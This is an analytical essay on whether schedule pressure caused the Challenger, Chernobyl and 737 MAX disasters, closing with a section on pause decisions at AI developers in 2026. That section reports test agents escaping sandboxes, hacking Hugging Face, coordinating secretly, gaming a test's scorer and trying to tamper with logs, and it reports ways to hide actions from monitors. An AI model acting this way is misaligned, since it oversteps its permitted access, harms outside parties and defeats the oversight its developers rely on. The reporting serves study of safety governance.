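Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the shock of a sudden emergency interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen, who concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after being startled. By that standard, the Ethiopian crew took a fairly ordinary amount of time to reach the cutout switches.

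Langewiesche wrote about what pilots ought to be able to do, but a manufacturer has to design for the pilots its customers employ. Even if he was right that standards were falling, Boeing was selling the MAX to the airlines he criticised, so any shortage of skilled pilots was a reason to make the aircraft less dependent on skill.

### Flying on after the first crash

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on false readings from the vanes. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both described the repeated nose-down movement and referred pilots to the runaway-stabiliser checklist, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency and distracted them from the checklist.

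Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, disagreed. She told Congress that pilots could not properly understand the fault without an explanation of MCAS, and that its symptoms differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. She thought it more serious that the FAA had not required training.

The directive allowed pilots to relieve the force on the column with the thumb switch before using the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches before they had finished trimming and then could not turn the trim wheel. Pilots who had only read the directive could easily have missed why the order mattered, which practising the sequence would probably have taught them.

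Airlines asked for more information, and on 10 November Boeing sent them a technical description of MCAS. On 27 November Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not depend solely on one sensor, because a trained pilot was "part of the system". They expected new software in "maybe six weeks-ish".

The date soon slipped, and by December the FAA expected the software in July 2019. In January Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about the revised MCAS, and wrote that its reasons for leaving the original out of the manuals remained valid. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate this proposal, but doubted that reading would be enough. The simulator tests were scheduled for 13 March. Between the two crashes Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

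### How much risk the FAA accepted

FAA staff estimated the danger on 3 December, almost four weeks after the directive. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation of MCAS, and expected 4,800 MAXs to fly over the fleet's 30-year life. They calculated that more than 15 fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people if Boeing never changed the software, even with the directive in force.

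The House committee converted the estimate of 15 crashes to one crash every two years. But the FAA never meant to leave MCAS as it was, and the fleet in December was a small fraction of 4,800 aircraft. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, there would be 15 crashes per 144,000 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months before the expected repair in July would total about 233 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes in that time is then 15 × 233 / 144,000, or about 0.024, roughly a 1 in 40 chance of another crash.

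If the software had arrived in six weeks, with about 300 aircraft flying, the chance would have been closer to 1 in 280, so the delay made the risk about seven times as high.

The estimate also depended heavily on how many pilots would fail. The table shows how the chance of a crash before July changes if more of them do, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of pilots who fail to respond properly | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one |
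|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.024 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | 70% |

These figures are rough, but they show that the FAA could not judge the risk without knowing how real crews would behave. By December, two crews were known to have met the fault, and one of them had crashed. If one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two encounters would have been only about 2 per cent (1 − 0.99²).

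The FAA could reasonably have answered that neither crew had seen the directive. Other crews might also have handled the fault without reporting it. But nobody had shown that the directive would reduce failures to one in 100.

Testing airline crews in a simulator could have checked this. If one crew in ten failed, a test of 30 crews would have produced three failures on average, compared with probably none at the FAA's rate. Because crews expect trouble in a simulator, a bad result would have been a strong reason to ground the fleet, though a good one would have proved little.

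### Did blaming the pilots make waiting seem unnecessary?

The FAA did not think pilot error fully explained the crash, but it relied on pilots to cope with the design until Boeing changed it. Dickson wrote to Congress that when the agency issued the directive, it had already decided to require a change to MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's senior safety official, described the directive as a stopgap. He said the flaws discovered after the crash had not alarmed him because the MAX's cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene.

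Blaming the Lion Air crew should have weakened the case for relying on pilots to handle the fault. If two airline pilots had failed, the FAA needed a reason to think others would do better. One possible reason was that other pilots now had the directive. Another was that flight 610 had been exceptional because of its miscalibrated vane, poor maintenance and struggling crew. According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, Bahrami and his colleagues took this second view on 14 February 2019 and called the crash a "one-off".

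In November, a directive was a defensible first response. Indonesia's preliminary findings had stressed equipment failures and inadequate safety measures at the airline, the German broadcaster DW reported. The switches had worked for the crew from Bali, and new software was apparently only weeks away. But the FAA could have named MCAS in the directive and required training.

The case became much weaker on 17 December, when Boeing presented its review of MCAS to the FAA. The company acknowledged that one of its main failure assessments had not analysed false readings from a single vane. Boeing had completed that assessment before making MCAS more powerful and had not repeated it. It had also treated repeated activation as no worse than a single one, although repeated activations had just worn down the crew of flight 610. Boeing maintained that none of this broke the regulations, and the FAA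 agreed in a draft review in February.

Boeing had further reason to doubt that it could rely on pilots. In June 2016 one of its engineers had written that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up badly out of trim, though the engineer did not consider this a safety problem. The committee also found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about its test pilot's slow response in the simulator. The FAA was therefore relying on pilots without evidence that should have made it more cautious.

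By the end of December, the evidence did not support the FAA's confidence in pilots. It did not prove that another crash was likely either, since even with a failure rate of one in ten, a crash before July would have been less likely than not. But a 22 per cent chance of losing an airliner would have been far too high, and the FAA had no good grounds for ruling it out.

It is harder to show that blaming the pilots caused the decision. The FAA refused to give the committee its internal messages about the risk estimate or to say which senior officials had known of the estimate. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. The committee's Democratic staff thought the FAA and Boeing had been predisposed to blame the crew, and the "one-off" remark fits that view. But the officials may have trusted the directive too much without thinking especially badly of the Lion Air pilots.

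After the second crash, the FAA at first still wanted proof that the aircraft was unsafe. On 11 March 2019 it said it had no data to act on. By the next day China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, while the FAA said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Other regulators had much the same evidence but would not let the aircraft fly while its safety was in doubt. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data and wreckage that pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash.

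## How far schedule pressure explains the disasters

Schedule pressure helped cause a disaster only if things would probably have gone differently had there been little to lose by waiting. Nobody can rerun January 1986 with a lighter flight schedule, so the evidence has to come from comparisons and from what happened after each disaster.

### Three reasons for doubt

All three cases were picked because they ended badly. If nine in ten large engineering projects ran under schedule pressure and the pressure did no harm, three disasters chosen at random would still all show it 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Finding schedule pressure in all three cases therefore proves little unless such pressure is less common among projects that ended well.

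Every shuttle flight in 1985 was under pressure from NASA's flight-rate targets, and every one landed safely. That pressure therefore can't explain why *Challenger*'s last flight was different. The cold explains the difference much better, but pressure may still explain why NASA was flying with the joint that failed at all.

Hindsight is another problem, because warnings are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. *The Challenger Accident*, from NASA's own history of the Marshall center, argues that the 1986 investigators interpreted earlier events in light of the disaster. In its account, Marshall's managers had weighed many successful motor firings against a few worrying pressure tests, judged the joints safe and told their superiors so. Even Leon Ray, who had argued for a redesign since 1977, told investigators that communication at Marshall was "very good" and that he could telephone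 anybody.

One remedy is to judge people by standards they set beforehand, because we can tell whether they met them without knowing what happened later. NASA required the joint to be fail-safe, but by the end of 1982 its managers had accepted that it wasn't. The Chernobyl test plan specified at least 700 megawatts, but the operators ran the test at lower power. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within about four seconds, but its own test pilot took more than ten.

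The emails are easier to misread in hindsight. A Boeing engineer's question in 2015 about relying on a single sensor looks prophetic because we know about the crashes. Engineers ask such questions on every aircraft, and nobody has counted the ones that turned out not to matter.

The same organisations often accepted delays. NASA called off *Challenger*'s launch the day before the disaster, Boeing delivered its first 787 more than three years late, and the Chernobyl staff put off their test for nine hours. If schedule pressure was so powerful, we need to explain why it didn't prevent these delays.

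In each of them, something other than an engineer's judgement settled the matter. NASA had a crosswind limit, the 787 wasn't ready to deliver, and the grid controller in Kiev needed electricity, so nobody had to win an argument about an uncertain danger. Schedule pressure probably has the most influence when the evidence is open to dispute and no rule determines the decision. This narrower claim fits the record better than saying that the schedule caused the decisions.

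### Greed, misjudgement, complexity or bad design

The simplest rival explanation, that managers knowingly traded lives for money, doesn't fit Thiokol's incentives well. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Diane Vaughan's book on the disaster by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, mentions a suspicion that Thiokol's managers were worried about their bid for a new booster contract. They may have been, but losing a shuttle would have hurt the company far more than delaying one. The worry would have been a reason to launch only if they thought a disaster very unlikely, which would mean they misjudged the risk.

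The evidence of deliberate wrongdoing is stronger at Boeing. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, and prosecutors tried nobody else. The deception affected what the FAA required pilots to learn, but it doesn't show that anyone at Boeing expected the aircraft to crash.

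Vaughan attributes the Challenger launch to honest misjudgement by people who were following the rules of their own culture. According to Aerossurance, she rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because engineers had analysed the damage before each flight and believed it was safe to fly. This doesn't refute Feynman, because he had used the comparison to criticise their reasoning, which could be bad even if they sincerely believed it.

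Her account includes schedule pressure, though it is often contrasted with the explanation that blames the schedule. She describes a "culture of production" at NASA in which both engineers and managers regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. This pressure would have shaped what seemed reasonable over years, so a manager could truthfully swear that he had felt no unusual pressure the night before the launch. Her theory conflicts with explanations based on deliberate wrongdoing much more than with those based on schedule pressure.

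The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents are unavoidable because, in certain systems, the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He called these "normal accidents". Barry Turner, another sociologist, thought that warning signs nearly always precede a disaster, often for years, and that people can prevent it by acting on them. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes both views.

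Chernobyl comes closest to Perrow's description, since xenon, steam, low power and the control rods combined in a way the operators could not have worked out in the control room. But physicists had measured the rods' fault in 1983, and the designers had written to the plants about it. The night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers named the part that would fail, and someone at Boeing had asked about the vane. Turner's view fits all three cases better, although Perrow helps explain why the people at the controls had so little chance of preventing disaster once things went wrong.

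The remaining cause is design error, without which none of these disasters would have happened in the way they did. A steel lip on the booster joint would probably have prevented the Challenger disaster, as would differently built control rods at Chernobyl and a comparison between the two angle-of-attack vanes on the 737 MAX in their cases. *The Challenger Accident* reports that in 1979 the company that made the O-rings told Marshall they were being used beyond what they were designed for. In 1980 a NASA committee recommended a programme of checks that included firing test motors at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA flew the first shuttle without carrying out that programme.

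Money was one cause of the design error. George Hardy of Marshall said that the booster tests had been too few and too mild. To save money in the short term, Marshall had tested whole motors late in development instead of testing components early, and by the time of those tests it was committed to one joint. This was budget pressure more than schedule pressure, and it came years before there was a launch date to meet.

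Design error also can't explain why the faults stayed in service once people knew about them. Engineers saw the joint open the wrong way in a test in 1977, and NASA was still flying it in January 1986. The RBMK's control rods went uncorrected for more than two years after their fault was known. Schedule pressure could explain those delays, but so could overconfidence, secrecy and neglect.

### What near-misses do to people

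Case studies can't separate these influences, but an experiment can isolate one of them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near-misses, events in which luck helped to prevent a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

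A second set of experiments tested whether near-misses also affect what people do next. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier course for a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might be damaged. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on failures and also gave one group a paragraph describing near-misses. That group was more likely to take the riskier option.

The participants felt safer, although their estimates of the probability of failure had apparently changed little. That is harder to defend than feeling safer because they had lowered their estimates. Lowering them could have been rational, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is smaller than one feared, just as 24 successful flights were some evidence about the shuttle's safety.

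People don't always respond this way. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied responses to near-misses in several settings, including a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that had not happened took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened became more careful.

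People at Thiokol and NASA interpreted the same evidence differently. After the January 1985 flight, Roger Boisjoly looked at the blackened grease behind the O-rings and concluded that the joint had nearly failed, while the managers who approved the next flight concluded that it had held. The experiments suggest that this difference could have affected how much risk each side would accept.

None of this shows that a tight schedule makes people more complacent, because the experiments varied information about near-misses and not the consequences of delay. The participants were also making choices about imaginary missions. For real missions, BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was better at recognising near-misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance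 of the project. Leaders who stress safety may run better projects in other ways too, so the link could have another cause. Still, the finding makes it plausible that leaders who talk constantly about deadlines make people worse at recognising near-misses.

### The 2023 review

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed the academic literature on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries such as healthcare, oil and rail. They searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33. They excluded papers that dealt only with the shuttle disasters, so the review is a useful check on whether the idea applies elsewhere.

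Schedule pressure does seem to affect how people work. "Production pressure", a broader term that covers any demand for more output, was one of the most consistent themes in the review, and 11 of the 14 healthcare papers discussed it. For instance, clinicians sometimes disconnected monitors before a patient had fully woken, to free the operating room sooner. The review also describes a study of train drivers by Naweed and others, based on interviews and observation. Drivers reported being more prone to take shortcuts and break procedures when they were running late and trying to recover the time. This is some of the most direct evidence that lateness itself affects behaviour, although it relies partly on drivers' own accounts.

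But the review can't show how much production pressure raises the chance of an accident. Most of the 33 papers were conceptual articles or studies of accidents and other existing records, and they offered few new data. The number of authors who mention pressure shows only how many consider it important. If they learned to look for it by reading about *Challenger*, they would find it whether or not it had done much harm. One person coded all the texts, and the review describes its model of the process as preliminary and untested.

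The review contains another reason for caution. Bogard and colleagues observed that in the oil and gas industry, shortcuts rarely lead to serious accidents and often help a company meet its targets. Shortcuts spread for this reason, so many organisations must have normalised deviations without having had a disaster. An investigator who finds such a deviation after an explosion therefore can't tell whether it was dangerous without knowing how often similar places have one and don't explode.

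### After the repairs

What happened after each disaster is another test of whether schedule pressure was to blame. Replacing a bad part should have been enough if that part was the whole problem, but if pressure also contributed and continued afterwards, we would expect trouble to return somewhere else.

NASA redesigned the booster joint after *Challenger*, and no joint failed in the shuttle's remaining 110 flights. In 1996, seven years before NASA lost *Columbia*, Vaughan warned in a passage quoted by Aerossurance that the agency was again under economic strain, as it had been in the years before *Challenger*, and that most of the senior people who had learned from that accident had left.

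By then NASA had promised to launch a connecting module for the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, which would complete the core of the station's American section. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off a shuttle's fuel tank and struck one of its boosters. NASA classified this as an action item and kept flying. Classifying it as an in-flight anomaly would have required more work before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the deadline had influenced managers' decisions. While *Columbia* was in orbit with a damaged wing, some of them worried that the foam might delay later flights.

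The February deadline can't explain why NASA came to tolerate foam loss, since tanks had been shedding foam for two decades. It better explains NASA's response to the October strike, when the agency had a fresh warning and a reason to keep flying. Vaughan's prediction deserves only limited credit. She foresaw that economic pressure would return, which was very likely at NASA, and a programme with a real chance of disaster on every flight might have lost another shuttle anyway.

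The aftermath of Chernobyl suggests the opposite. The Soviet authorities altered the control rods of the remaining RBMKs, added fixed absorbers to the cores and sped up the emergency shutdown. Chernobyl's three surviving units resumed operation, and the last of them ran until December 2000, through years when Ukraine badly needed the electricity. None had a power surge like Unit 4's. The authorities also tightened training and procedures, so this record can't be attributed to the design changes alone. But the demand for electricity evidently didn't cause a second such disaster once engineers had dealt with the reactor's worst faults.

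Boeing's revised MCAS compares both vanes and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. In December 2020 Congress went well beyond this technical fix by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directly addressed concealment and weak oversight. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot, and it gives the agency more say over the company employees who act on its behalf.

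The act did not address the commercial pressure, and Congress soon felt some of it. The act required airliners certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting crews. Two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, would miss that date. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit, and Congress exempted both versions in return for other improvements, including a further check on angle-of-attack readings. The exemption may have been sensible, but Congress granted it because the aircraft were late.

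On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the job, so no inspector knew to check it.

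In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA had not dealt effectively with Boeing's repeated lapses. Workers had told investigators that they felt pressed to work too fast. Ed Pierson had asked for a halt to production at the same factory in 2018 because tired people were working out of sequence. The door plug failure supports his warning more strongly than the crashes did. But the NTSB said the cause was Boeing's failure to control how people removed and refitted parts, and workers on a slower line with the same poor records could have missed those bolts too.

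The FAA responded in January 2024 by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's production lines. Unlike the redesigned parts, a cap like this reduces the reward for hurrying, at least while it lasts.

### When NASA waited

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Five of its thrusters stopped working on the approach, and helium leaked from the system that fed them. The crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Engineers spent the summer trying to work out whether the thrusters could be trusted on the way home, and Boeing believed they could. On 24 August NASA decided to send Starliner back empty and keep the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could bring them home, which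 it did the following March.

NASA made the decision even though it embarrassed the agency and hurt Boeing, an important contractor, so pressure to proceed doesn't always win. Bill Nelson, who had flown on *Columbia* just before the *Challenger* disaster and by then ran NASA, said that the loss of the two shuttles had influenced the decision. NASA also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, as Thiokol's engineers had expected it to in 1986, so nobody had to show that the thrusters would fail.

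Waiting was unusually easy, though. The astronauts were safe where they were, another company could bring them home, and no planetary launch window was about to close. Starliner landed without them on 7 September. Its safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, just as the shuttle's earlier safe landings hadn't shown that the O-rings were sound.

Although NASA eventually refused to trust the spacecraft with a crew, its earlier decision to launch one looks less cautious. The crew launched with a known helium leak, which managers had judged small enough to accept, and after thruster trouble on earlier test flights. In February 2026 the agency classified the mission as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its new head, Jared Isaacman, said that poor leadership and decision-making were more troubling than the faulty hardware, and that NASA's wish to have two companies able to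 carry astronauts had influenced its decisions.

### A judgement on each disaster

Schedule pressure explains a substantial part of the *Challenger* disaster. The evidence is strongest for 1985, when NASA knew enough about the joint to plan a repair but kept flying in the meantime. With a less demanding timetable, it would probably have stopped flying, or at least learned much more about the joint. The evidence is weaker for the teleconference. The managers had come to trust the joint, and some of them might have resisted a new temperature limit even with weeks to spare. The design error was the more basic cause, and the cold explains why the disaster happened that morning.

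Commercial pressure explains a great deal about the 737 MAX crashes, more than shortage of time does. Boeing's promise that pilots could avoid simulator training was the main reason to keep quiet about MCAS, and it would have been just as valuable on a slower programme. The race with Airbus pushed Boeing towards the old airframe and made late changes expensive. The race probably contributed to both crashes, but MCAS's reliance on a single vane could have come from ordinary bad engineering. Grounding the fleet after the Lion Air crash would have been very costly, and it is reasonable to suspect that this weighed on Boeing and the FAA. But the officials' misplaced trust in pilots could by itself explain the decision not to ground the fleet.

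At Chernobyl, schedule pressure explains little of what happened on the night of the accident. There is no direct evidence that anyone in the control room was short of time. The reactor's design and the designers' failure to explain it to the operators account for most of the disaster. Pressure to produce electricity may have done more damage earlier, when Unit 4 entered service without its test and the industry left known faults uncorrected, but the evidence is too weak to call that pressure more than a possible contributing cause.

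## Go-or-wait decisions at AI developers in 2026

An AI developer must decide whether to go ahead or wait throughout a model's development. It decides whether to keep training the model, let its staff use it, give it safety research to do, or release it to customers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, faced such decisions after their systems had misbehaved, and sometimes they waited.

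### Four decisions

The companies make all four decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what development or release follows. They also need approval from the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if their case relies heavily on the risk that rival systems would pose anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies.

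OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bars the company from deploying a model if the risks that remain after safeguards exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Formally, the burden of proof is on those who want to proceed. But OpenAI describes most of its thresholds for losing control of a model as exploratory, so a decision about a model that exceeds its instructions depends heavily on judgement.

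Pausing a training run mainly causes delay, because the developer can resume it later, but it also holds up the models that build on that run. Some go-or-wait decisions are small and frequent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitors that alert staff when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

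Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and delaying that use deprives staff of their most capable tool. An internal model may also have access that no customer would get. In July OpenAI described a model that often kept looking for ways out of its restricted test environment when earlier models would have stopped. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model used widely inside a company could interfere with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days to publish an analysis after the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis appears.

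Safety research is a special case of internal use, because waiting to use a model slows down the safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. But if a partly aligned model helps judge whether the next model is safe, its results may be unreliable. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

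Delaying a release costs a developer sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. It may also keep a tool from people who would use it well, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own software.

### Revenue and a changing lead

Both companies had a great deal of business to lose. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). In September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a similar figure for OpenAI, also from unnamed sources. Neither figure is certain, but they suggest that the two companies had similar revenue.

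The technical lead among AI developers changed within weeks. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released a week earlier, led with 58 points.

A pause in training costs less than grounding a fleet of aircraft, because the developer can keep selling its existing models. But when a lead lasts only a few weeks, even a two-week delay can decide who has the best model on sale. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds rivalry between the United States and China to the sources of pressure. At the briefing where OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to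 advance the field and prepare for similar progress elsewhere (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to wait regardless of what its competitors did. Its first scaling policy, published in 2023, required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI.

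On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy. The new one separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The person who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

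The argument against pausing is strongest when the company considering a pause really is more careful than its rivals. But every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise would apply often in a market like that of September 2026, when leads were short and developers knew little about each other's unreleased work.

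In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That leaves the decision to managers under competitive pressure, which the old pledge might have helped them resist.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products had. The models, working as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

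The break-in followed OpenAI's decision to resume testing. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

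OpenAI could have kept the tests off until someone had worked out what the agents had been doing. By its own account, the information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests, which is a different problem from schedule pressure.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of what had happened. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, and one was from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had used the message board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and also tried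 to tamper with logs.

OpenAI likewise concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to cheat. The agreement is reassuring, but the investigators relied on OpenAI's own records and had little time. METR said that, apart from the exceptions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR has also acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

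### The pauses and the release of Astra

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then allowed each use again once it met new security rules. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. This form of training rewards a model's successful attempts. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

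On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

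OpenAI meanwhile had to decide what to do with Astra, a new model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This wording suggests that the government was not making the decision.

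Further tests confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released it on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argued that the company's safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The company had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model stuck on a task would attack surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to sell, and it is hard to know how far any such test predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere.

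OpenAI paused again later in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out a route that agents could exploit undetected with more effort.

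METR and Redwood gave outsiders another reason for caution on 22 October, when they reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

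A lot can change during a short pause. In the 11 days that OpenAI paused, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Both companies had presumably planned these launches before the pause began, so the timing does not show that they took advantage of it.

OpenAI also shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model and praised it for staying within such limits. Shelving its successor is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer waiting because of a model's own behaviour.

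### Objections from staff

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry, including a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

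Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in. They alleged that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

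The public statements do not show who is right. Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside investigators, and people outside the company depend heavily on its staff to tell them what to look for.

### Amodei's essay and its opponents

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

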